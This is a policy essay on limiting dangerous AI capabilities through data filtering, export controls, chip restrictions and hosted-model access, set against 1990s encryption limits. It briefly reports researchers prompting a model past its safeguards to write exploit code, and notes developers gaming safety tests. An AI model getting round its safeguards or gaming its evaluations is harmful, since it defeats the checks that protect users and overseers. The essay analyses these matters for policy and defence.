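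The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge and common sense, but much worse on questions about the excluded subject. They did no better than chance in a version of the test that prevented them from comparing the possible answers. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of text about that subject, more than ten times as much as the best post-training safeguards withstood. Further training on unrelated text did not teach them the subject either, though it quickly undid one of the post-training safeguards.

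O'Brien and colleagues do not consider 10,000 steps many. Anyone who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands more at little extra cost. They think collecting good text on the missing subject would be harder. The dataset they used contains only fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge, yet it and its related tests cost more than $200,000 to create. If they are right, filtering makes the attacker pay for expertise, which has not become cheap as fine-tuning has. But they acknowledge that nobody knows how much effort it would take to assemble truly dangerous material, or how well a model would learn from it.

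Even with a perfect filter, a model could still use dangerous information that a user gives it or that it finds with a search tool. The researchers point out that a person who can search for the information may not need much help from the model.

Filtering also seems to work on knowledge but not on general tendencies. When other researchers removed toxic text from training data, the models were not consistently harder to turn toxic. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because scientific facts are precise and appear in relatively few documents, while being rude or willing to help with a harmful request requires no precise knowledge. On this view, a filter could keep the recipe for a toxic gas out of the chemistry model, but it would not make the model refuse to help a poisoner who already had it.

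OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss looks less encouraging. The company cut several sets of biology-related training data roughly in half, yet gpt-oss performed about as well in biology as o4-mini, a model with similar general abilities and no such cut. This result is compatible with *Deep Ignorance*. Half of a large collection of biology texts probably still contains most of the facts, whereas O'Brien and colleagues removed nearly everything their filter could find. OpenAI also compared two separate models, so other differences between them could have hidden an effect of the cut.

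Later research has mostly supported thorough filtering. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), Rathi and Radford filter individual tokens, because unwanted passages often appear in otherwise useful documents. *DETER* (2026), a study of a related method, reports that token filtering preserves more useful knowledge and becomes more effective as models grow. But the largest model Rathi and Radford tested had only 1.8 billion parameters. *DETER* also reports that stronger tests of tamper-resistant training, which prepares a model for simulated attempts to retrain it, found much less durability than earlier studies had.

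Some developers of biological models already filter their training data as a safeguard. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) gives the examples of Evo 2 and ESM3-open, whose training data leaves out certain viral genomes or proteins. It reviews earlier work on language models and finds that filtering takes orders of magnitude more computation to undo than other safeguards do. But other researchers have somewhat improved Evo 2's abilities in the excluded area, and nobody knows how it would have performed with the data left in.

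Only a company that can pay for pretraining can filter the pretraining data. A small developer can cheaply teach a downloaded model to refuse questions about toxic gases, but it cannot easily remove what the model has already learned. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the host of a closed model could also filter out sensitive knowledge, keep it in a separate database, and let the model consult it only for trusted users.

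### Moonshot's attempt to reduce hacking ability

Biological threats are a fairly distinct subject, but hacking overlaps heavily with ordinary programming. Moonshot tried to separate hacking from programming in Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes as a version of K3 with much more post-training. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that the company noticed the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as post-training increased. It traced the improvement to security-related text in the general training data and security tasks in reinforcement learning. For the open release, Moonshot removed both but kept the general coding tasks.

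Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of Moonshot's own test, which measures how often a model can exploit real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |

Removing the material did not ruin the product, which gives some reason for hope. It doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, and also put K3.1 Pro below DeepSeek's competing open model, which the unfiltered version would have beaten. But the released model still scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, against 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The unfiltered version might have scored higher.

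The comparison with K3 is more discouraging, because the removal cut fewer than ten points from the roughly 57 that the new training would have added to the hacking score. One likely reason is that understanding why software fails helps a programmer either repair it or attack it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* leaves open whether filtering can separate offensive hacking from defensive security. Moonshot's result suggests that a large part of hacking ability comes with general coding skill.

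Timing may be another reason. Moonshot was working on a model that had already gone through K3's training, and *DETER* reports that filtering suppresses an ability less when it begins late, so the result is a weak test of what Moonshot could have achieved by filtering from the start of pretraining. It also applies only to the model as Moonshot left it. Outside researchers can test the released model but cannot repeat the comparison, because Moonshot has not published the unfiltered version.

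AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot aims not to release weights that "would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". According to Maier, Moonshot considers K3.1 Pro weaker than closed models that have been public for at least three months. The company also argues that open models help defenders, such as teams checking old software that rarely gets a security review.

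Moonshot's standard is relative to closed models, so it will allow itself to publish more capable models as closed ones improve. Moonshot also treats an ability in a hosted model as equivalent to the same ability in a downloadable one, although a host can block a customer who is attacking a hospital and Moonshot cannot block someone who has downloaded its model. The Decoder reports that Britain's AI Security Institute has put open models four to seven months behind closed ones. The institute nevertheless describes open models' growing hacking ability as "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

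### Deciding what to train and testing the result

Even when fine-tuning is cheap, developers still have to decide how a model should behave. A parent who asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix needs an answer that could also help a poisoner. The developer has to choose how much detail to give, and training on 100,000 preference comparisons will only make the model apply that choice more consistently. A small company that trains on somebody else's free comparisons inherits their choices, perhaps without noticing.

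Filtering requires similar decisions. O'Brien and colleagues avoided most of them by using an existing test to define what their models should not know, but they acknowledge that real limits would have grey areas. Moonshot separated security tasks from general coding, but an exercise in finding a flaw so that someone can fix it could reasonably count as either.

Checking the result is expensive because a good test needs expert authors. The $200,000 research dataset and its tests cost about 500 times as much as fine-tuning a small model on 100,000 AI-labelled comparisons. For one of its biology tests, OpenAI had scientists with doctorates write out laboratory procedures they had used themselves and that were not available online. OpenAI kept 52 of the more than 100 procedures they submitted. Another 12 experts answered questions about the procedures to provide a human score for comparison.

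Even tests written by experts can mislead. O'Brien and colleagues found that someone who always picked the longest answer would score 46% on a standard multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological threats, compared with 25% for random guessing. A model could therefore seem to know the subject when it had only learned to pick long answers. They removed the items that three other models could answer without seeing the question, which left 868 items.

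An overall score can also hide the most important difference between models. In a US government evaluation, Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability, and beat the previous best open-weight model, according to NIST, the US standards agency. But it failed to run its own code in any of 41 tasks involving the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. The strongest models in the comparison did so in an average of 20 of those tasks, TechInformed reports.

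Cheap training makes testing harder as well. A developer that knows the questions in a safety test can train its model to refuse them without making it much safer on other questions, so testers have to keep some questions secret and replace them regularly. Every retrained copy is also a new model that may behave differently from the original.

Mistakes in filtering are even harder to correct. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* warns that a developer may discover a faulty filter only after a long training run and then have to start again. Companies also often don't report how much data they filtered, which makes it hard for others to learn from their results. Maier suggests asking other developers to publish the kind of with-and-without comparison that Moonshot published.

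## Where the comparison with encryption holds and where it fails

Critics of AI controls often cite the encryption limits as proof that a government cannot contain software. The two cases are similar enough to make this a serious warning, but a leading AI model is much harder to create than an encryption program and can do a different kind of harm.

| Point of comparison | Encryption in the 1990s | AI models in late 2026 | Does it hold? |
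|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | A program fitted on a floppy disk | The weights of a top open model fit on a hard drive | Yes, for open-weight models |
| Demand | Banks, online shops and office users | Businesses, programmers and private users | Yes |
| Foreign suppliers | 805 products from 35 countries | A few companies, mostly Chinese | Partly |
| Numerical limit | Faster computers weakened a fixed key length | Better methods weaken a fixed compute threshold | Yes |
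| Creating it | One programmer could use published mathematics | A company needs thousands of chips | No |
| Running it | Any office computer could do it | The largest models need data-centre chips | No |
| Main use | Protects the user | Can protect the user or help attack others | No |
| Withdrawal | Impossible once people had copies | Possible for hosted models | Only for open-weight models |

### What the two technologies share

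Encryption programs and model weights are both files, and a government that fails to stop the first copy has little chance of stopping the rest. Export law makes this harder. Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, explains that export rules generally exempt software in the public domain, which would seem to include most published weights. Even when the rules apply, the export is usually an electronic transfer that no customs officer sees, so officials need audits and digital forensics to prove a violation. Other rules cover any software bound for a chemical weapons programme, but a company that posts a file for everyone has no particular recipient to check.

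Ordinary demand is strong in both cases. Banks wanted encryption for routine business, and many people now have routine reasons to want a model they can run themselves. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes East African farmers who diagnose disease in cassava plants with a model that runs on their phones without a signal.

Compute thresholds also become outdated, as key lengths did. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, about twice the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model released less than three years after GPT-4, took an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well below the threshold. It still scored higher on Epoch AI's capabilities index, with 148 compared with 126 for the first version of GPT-4.

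### What makes a frontier model different

Zimmermann could write PGP with well-known methods and a computer, but producing a frontier base model also takes data, engineers and many chips. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 price, the estimated computation for Kimi K2.5 would have cost about $4 million, and that for GPT-5 about $46 million, though Epoch AI labels its GPT-5 estimate speculative. These figures exclude experiments and failed runs, which cost several times as much as final runs at the companies Denain and Wu studied. A hobbyist can't pay that much, but a large foreign company beyond the government's reach can.

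Publishing the weights removes most of this difference, since anyone who downloads them can rent the chips to run the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by Britain's AI Security Institute, puts the cost of a long simulated attack on a company network at about $46 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported in August 2025 that even models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year.

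The two technologies also differ in the harm they can do. Encryption can hide a criminal's plans from the police, but it does not break into computers. A model that is good at finding software flaws can help its user attack programs as well as repair them. The case for restricting such a model is therefore stronger than the case for restricting encryption was. The restriction may also do less damage. Weak encryption exposed its users to eavesdroppers, whereas keeping a model's weights private deprives some defenders of a tool but does not make anyone's computer easier to attack.

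When a company hosts an AI model on its servers, a government can order it to cut off access, a power governments never had over encryption programs. A sponsored post published by ISACA, an association for people who audit and secure computer systems, argues that the question used to be whether a technology could leave the country and is now whether a government can cut off access altogether. In June 2026, a US order led Anthropic to switch off two models worldwide. No official could have switched off PGP this way, and none could now switch off a downloaded copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

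### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

In the 1990s, surveys of foreign encryption products showed whether a customer who was refused one product could buy something similar elsewhere. The closest equivalent for AI is the lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones. The longer the lag, the longer companies can hold back a dangerous ability by keeping their weights private.

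Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures how far open models lag behind closed ones with an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale. He counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as well as the open model to when the open model's weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. No better open model had appeared by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The lag grows by a day every day until a stronger open model comes out, so the same model can be described as two or three months behind, depending on the date.

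His figures for earlier releases follow no steady trend. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in the summer of 2026.

Other researchers use different tests. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into its index, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a version of that index limited to hacking. CAISI, an American government centre, adds its own tests to public ones in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Mozilla compares the length of the tasks models can complete. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by yaroslavvb, uses a second index from Artificial Analysis.

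| Source | Ability measured | Open-weight models | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2 at release, 3 by 3 December |
| Epoch AI | General | Average for early 2026 | 4 |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | Overall trend | 4.4 |
| yaroslavvb | General | GLM-5.2 | 3.4 |
| CAISI | General | GLM-5.2 | 6 |
| CAISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| AISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 |
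| Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |

The two general estimates for GLM-5.2 differ by almost three months, probably in large part because they use different tests. In CAISI's evaluation, GLM-5.2 scored 75% on SWE-bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On CAISI's own unpublished test, which asks a model to rewrite a program in another language, the scores were 42% and 78%. Developers can train for public tests on purpose, or let the questions slip into their training data by accident. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, similarly found that open models were 4 to 6 months behind on public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones.

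The lag also depends on the ability being measured. Kimi K3 was only about three months behind in Raschka's general comparison, but Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that it scored 32% in the government assessment of hacking, while the top American models averaged 76.2%. AISI found GLM-5.2 four months behind on short hacking tasks and almost seven months behind on long simulated attacks, though it had fewer long tests and trusts them less. In 2025 it estimated the gap at 6 to 10 months.

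For late 2026, a reasonable estimate of the gap is three to four months for general ability on familiar tests and four to seven months for hacking. The gap is probably longer on unfamiliar work. These figures count from the public release of a closed model, and Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. An official who learned about a dangerous ability before its release would therefore have more warning than these figures show.

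### Who publishes the leading open models

Artificial Analysis's late-2026 ranking of open-weight models, *オープンウェイトモデルの比較*, puts Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and Tencent's Hy4 at the top, followed by models from DeepSeek and Z.ai. All four companies are Chinese. Franzen (2026) reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that Kimi K3.1 Pro also scored higher on Artificial Analysis's main index than two American closed models, Meta's Muse Wonder and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Amazon's Ergo, which Raschka rates the best American open model, was 175 days behind the closed frontier when it came out in December.

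The leading open-weight models are now all foreign, so if the United States banned American companies from publishing weights, people everywhere could still download a better model from Moonshot. This argument was weaker for American software makers in the 1990s, when their foreign rivals' encryption products were often no stronger than their own.

However, the supply of models is much more concentrated than the supply of encryption was. The 1999 survey found encryption products in 35 countries, and volunteers could write more. Only a few companies publish models close to the frontier, and the leading ones are Chinese. An agreement with the Chinese government would therefore cover most of them, whereas the Clinton administration had to persuade 32 other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement and still failed to control what volunteers wrote. But other companies might take the Chinese developers'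 place. Lambert, writing for Interconnects, describes Moonshot as competing with Anthropic and OpenAI on far fewer resources, which suggests that a new supplier would not need a budget as large as theirs.

Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the Chinese developer Z.ai voluntarily held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks in August because of the model's hacking ability and let selected security partners use it first. Z.ai had trained the model to find software flaws. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the company then published the weights under a licence with few restrictions, while OpenAI and Anthropic still require organisations to register before using their strongest models for such work.

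### What commentators conclude from the 1990s

The American order of June 2026 reminded several writers of the encryption limits. In the subtitle of *From PGP to Mythos*, a history for the news site TechCrunch, Franceschi-Bicchierai (2026) wrote that such export controls "didn't stop anyone". The technology analyst Benedict Evans (2026) compared the order to past restrictions on Apple's PowerMac and on browsers with 128-bit encryption, which he said had not lasted.

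The claim that encryption export limits "didn't stop anyone" is right about how the limits ended but too strong, since they kept strong encryption out of most ordinary software for years. The claim applies better to AI misuse, where a few determined people matter most.

In *H200*, an essay about American chip exports, Lewis lists failed controls on satellites, encryption, computer chips and drones. He argues that most failed because customers who were refused built or bought substitutes, and American companies lost the market. When the United States would not sell drones to Turkey, for example, Turkey developed its own and became a competitor. Lewis recommends that the United States sell widely to keep its technical lead.

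He probably overstates the damage from the encryption limits. He writes that foreign companies were displacing American software makers until the rules changed, but the Commerce Department's 1996 study found that American software still dominated world markets. His best precedent for a compute threshold is the 1990s limit on computer exports, which officials set in millions of theoretical operations per second. Buyers evaded the limit by combining weaker chips, and officials had to keep raising it as ordinary chips improved.

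Most of Lewis's examples involve governments and large companies that could develop a substitute. A poisoner who is refused cannot train a frontier model and has to wait until somebody else publishes one. Lewis's argument is therefore strong evidence that controls will not keep China from building advanced AI, but much weaker evidence that they will fail to stop criminals. He also mentions a few successes, such as controls on the designs of military jet engine parts, and explains that these protected the knowledge of how to build the parts as well as the parts themselves. Controls may be able to protect the knowledge of how to run a large training programme in the same way, at least until experienced staff move to another company.

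Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) focuses on hardware. It argues that restricting chips made sense when computing power depended almost entirely on physical machines, but that smuggling and more efficient methods have weakened the approach. Its main example is DeepSeek, which released a competitive model despite the restrictions. The article concedes that the controls seem to limit Chinese companies' computing power, so it shows only that they are incomplete. It recommends combining several kinds of control, including limits on who can use hosted models.

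### The Cold War controls on computers

Supporters of export controls can cite a longer-lasting precedent than the limits on encryption. In 1949 the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which for 45 years tried to keep strategic technology, especially computers, from the Soviet bloc. Galeev and Sastry, in *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, conclude that it worked "for all intents and purposes", although people at the time constantly complained that it did not.

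The complaints had a basis, since Soviet agents smuggled in mainframes and supercomputers, and member governments often overlooked violations because their companies wanted the sales. In the early 1980s, Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway supplied computer-controlled machine tools that helped the Soviet navy build quieter submarines. Galeev and Sastry treat this as a failure of enforcement. Lewis objects to the American response because he believes the tighter controls that followed drove American toolmakers out of business.

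Galeev and Sastry think CoCom succeeded partly because the leading producers of computers coordinated their rules. But the Soviet Union wasted much of what it acquired. A truck factory, weapons plants, the state tourist agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee could all be trying to get the same IBM computer, sometimes through different intelligence agencies. CoCom's contribution is hard to measure because the Soviet economy used smuggled computers so badly that it might have fallen behind even without an embargo.

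The mainframe precedent is still useful because it involves physical goods. Each factory that wanted a mainframe had to smuggle its own, whereas one smuggled encryption program could be copied to every computer in the country. Advanced AI needs both chips and software, so each precedent applies to part of it. Limits on chips can slow the training of new models and make it harder to run them for millions of users, even if some chips get through. But they cannot remove weights that people have already downloaded, and they hardly affect someone who needs a few answers from a rented machine.

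China is also a harder target than the Soviet Union was. Galeev and Sastry point out that it can retaliate by restricting rare earth minerals and that it has recruited specialists from the leading makers of chips and chipmaking equipment. They add that China has an export market, whereas the Soviet Union never developed computer companies able to compete globally. CoCom existed before transistors transformed the industry, while the United States now has to build a coalition while the competition is under way. Galeev and Sastry therefore expect chip controls to achieve less than CoCom did, and they recommend better tracking of chips and closer cooperation with allies.

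### What a delay is worth

The encryption limits delayed the spread of strong encryption, and intelligence agencies benefited throughout the delay without having to prepare for anything. Ordinary users had poor security as a result, in some cases long after the limits ended.

A delay in the spread of an AI ability has to prove its worth much faster. A simple formula gives its net value:

V = D(h − c) + P(D)

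D is the delay in months, h is the harm that each month of delay prevents, and c is the burden that each month places on legitimate users. P(D) is the lasting benefit of whatever defenders complete during the delay. For encryption, D was many years and P(D) was close to zero. For AI, D may be only a few months, so P(D) matters more unless h is very large or c is very small.

Suppose a new model would help criminals cause $50 million of damage a month, and going without it would cost legitimate users $80 million a month. A three-month delay causes a net loss of $90 million, so it is worthwhile only if defenders use the time to prevent more than $90 million of later damage. Now suppose the developer offers the model through its own servers but holds back the weights. Most legitimate users can work as usual, and the cost to them might fall to $20 million a month. The same delay then produces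 a net gain of $90 million even if defenders do nothing. These figures are invented, but they show why a delay in publishing weights is easier to justify than a delay in all access. Users who need a private or offline copy would still bear the cost.

Hacking offers the best evidence about P(D), because defenders can repair software before attackers get an equally capable model. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a limited group of defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated attacks on its own. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Z.ai published GLM-5.3, which has similar abilities, four to five months after Mythos Preview appeared. GLM-5.3 was probably still weaker by Barry's measure, so defenders may have had a longer head start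 against the most advanced attacks.

Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has an interest in showing that its restricted release was worthwhile. Their total counts the flaws that defenders found, whether or not users have received the repairs. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) showed that GLM-5.3 could work out how to attack a browser from repairs that the browser's maker had published but not yet delivered to users. A delay is much less useful if repairs are public for weeks before they reach users, because each repair can show an attacker where the flaw is.

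Foreign suppliers limit the delay, D. An American company can keep its weights private for ten years, but the delay ends when a company elsewhere publishes an equally capable model. If the gap in hacking ability stays at about five months, defenders will have about that long with each new ability before it becomes freely available. This is a lasting advantage for an organisation that repairs its systems quickly, but little help to a hospital that updates its software once a year.

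Defenders have less to fix when the danger is a recipe for a toxic gas. Officials could restrict an ingredient or stock an antidote, but either would probably take longer than five months. The main benefit of a short delay would then be the attacks it prevented during those months. That could plausibly justify the delay if the model would help someone kill hundreds of people, but the delay would be hard to defend if the model added little to what a search engine already provides.

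The two weeks before Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights were enough for its partners to test the model and warn some software makers. Few of those makers could have written a fix and delivered it to all their users before the release.

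## Controls that do not depend on fine-tuning being expensive

Removing a model's refusals costs a few hundred dollars, but it requires the model's weights, which the developer needed a great many chips to produce. Governments can restrict who holds the weights and who gets the chips, and these controls work just as well when fine-tuning gets cheaper. Governments can also regulate the largest developers as companies, or prepare for a dangerous ability to spread anyway.

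| Control | What it acts on | What has to stay scarce | What it cannot reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to hosted models | Who may use a developer's servers | Copies of the weights | Downloaded models and foreign hosts |
| Chips and remote computing | Large amounts of computing power | Advanced chips | Small training runs and finished models |
| Licensing of weights | The decision to publish | Companies able to build a strong model | Published copies and foreign publishers |
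| Duties on large developers | How a company behaves | Money and staff for frontier work | People who modify published models |
| Preparation for spread | The damage that misuse causes | Nothing, but defenders need time | Harms that move faster than defences |

### Switching off a hosted model

In June 2026 the US government found out how quickly it could withdraw a hosted model. On 9 June Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which shared one underlying model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defending computer systems.

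Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way to prompt Fable 5 past some of its safeguards. The model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive told officials about the finding. Rozenshtein (2026) reports in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. Sacks said the technique made a cyber weapon operable.

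At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence to export or transfer either model to any foreign person, including foreigners in the United States and its own foreign employees. It could not reliably check users' nationality on the spot, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone.

The department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company, without public notice, that it now needs a licence for something it could previously do without one. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that officials had often sent such letters to chip exporters about particular customers, but never one this broad.

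Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department set interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia. The letter applied much more broadly than that regulation suggests, since it covered a Canadian programmer as well as a Chinese intelligence officer.

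It was also unclear whether Anthropic had exported anything. American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. But someone who uses Fable 5 sends a question and receives an answer without seeing the model's weights or code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat that exchange as a release of the model's technology. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend the department's authority to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the department already had that authority.

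Officials had two possible answers. Rozenshtein suggests that some of a model's outputs, such as instructions for a cyberattack, could themselves count as controlled technology. That theory would justify blocking those outputs, but it supports a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters don't work. The other answer is that a foreign company can distill the model by asking it enough questions and training its own model on the replies. Harvard Law Review compares this to an engineer laboriously working backwards from a finished program to its source code. Despite that possibility, the export rules do not treat giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

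The administration feared that hostile users could get past the safeguards and reach the model's full hacking ability. Anthropic says Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. The company replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the bypass technique was narrow and had revealed only minor flaws that other public models could find. It added that no developer can yet make a model completely resistant to such techniques, so the same standard would stop nearly every new release.

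Anthropic later tested eight other models, and all of them could write the same exploit code. They included Anthropic's much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7 from Moonshot, a company that American officials could not order to shut down. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but anyone with the Amazon report could check it. If the result is right, the government had good reason to worry about the model, but the exploit code was a poor example of the safeguards failing.

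On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to a list of trusted partners and their foreign employees. The list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026), *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

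*Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026) concludes that the order was hard to sustain while similar abilities were available elsewhere. Foreign availability was part of the problem, as it had been for encryption. But the government also got a stronger filter and promises of early access to future models, so officials could reasonably say that the order had achieved its purpose.

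The order showed that a government can withdraw a hosted model worldwide in an evening, however cheap fine-tuning is, because no user has a copy to retrain. The order's legality remained unsettled. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority.

A control this abrupt also encourages customers to leave. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reports that Japanese developer Sakana advertised a model with "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". American defence contractor Palantir advised its customers to use open-weight models for similar reasons. When customers switch from a hosted model to an open-weight one, nobody can monitor their use as the host could.

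Selective access causes less damage than a shutdown. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that OpenAI was also asked to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first. A host that admits approved users has time to check them, whereas Anthropic had only a Friday evening to do so.

Anthropic has since worked with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to propose a common scale for how serious a bypass is. It would score how much the bypass adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it allows, how much effort an attacker needs, and how easy it is to discover. The first criterion is in effect a test of foreign availability, which officials could ignore when they licensed encryption. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would have scored close to zero on that criterion.

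### Restricting chips and rented computing

Chips are physical goods, and each additional one has to come from a factory. Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, writes that controls on such goods have worked far better than controls on software and data. Until late 2026, however, a Chinese company that couldn't import advanced American chips could legally rent them in another country. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this gap to a 2009 opinion in which the Commerce Department decided that providing computing power was not an export.

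Under a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if it knows the centre will provide large amounts of computing to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. If a data centre takes on such customers later, its owner or operator needs a licence too. The rule also applies to companies with a parent in one of those countries, so a Chinese firm can't avoid it by renting through a foreign subsidiary. The rule still does not treat renting itself as an export.

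Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* equates 790 million units with roughly 50,000 high-end chips, so the new threshold equals about 760 of those chips.

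With 16-bit arithmetic, 12 million units amount to 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. The time that a cluster of this size would need for a training run is the run's FLOP divided by that speed:

| Training run | FLOP | Time at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning Kimi K2.6 on 100 million tokens | 1.9 × 10¹⁹ | 25 seconds |
| Training Kimi K2.5 (Epoch AI's estimate) | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 3 months |
| A model at California's threshold | 10²⁶ | 4.2 years |

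Real training runs often reach less than half of a chip's full speed, which would at least double these times. Even so, the fine-tuning job would take no more than a minute or two, and in practice a customer would use a few chips for longer. The rule therefore does not restrict cheap fine-tuning, and was not meant to. It makes frontier pretraining and large-scale reinforcement learning harder for Chinese companies, which publish the leading open-weight models. If it works, people who retrain models will have fewer strong new models to start from.

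A patient company could still train a model like Kimi K2.5 below the threshold in less than a year. The threshold is fixed, so it will also go out of date as better methods make it possible to train more capable models on 760 chips. Splitting the work among several sites would not easily get around it, because data centres that share resources over a network count as one.

The other main part of the rule requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials think chips are likely to be diverted. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, reports that companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports. The Bureau of Industry and Security also exempted the systems that shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts. Data centres that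 already served the restricted customers have 90 days to get a licence, so the rule's effect will not be visible before 2027.

Many restricted chips reached China despite earlier controls. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power ended up there. If each chip and its cooling used 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, that would be 750,000 to 1 million chips, or about a thousand times the new threshold. American policy has also been inconsistent. In January 2026, the same bureau stopped presuming that it would refuse exports of chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China and began to consider them case by case (Baker McKenzie, *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*).

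A control that leaks can still make what it restricts harder to get. Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, concludes that chip controls can delay China but cannot secure a lasting American lead. An article in Just Security reaches a similar conclusion and gives fine-tuning as one reason, since people around the world now improve and adapt published models. Both conclusions are about whether the United States can stay ahead. A much leakier control can be acceptable if the goal is only to gain some months before a dangerous ability becomes freely available.

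### Licensing the release of weights

A developer gives up control of its model when it publishes the weights. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still reduce the risk, but only at the right chokepoints. His argument implies that officials have different tasks before and after publication.

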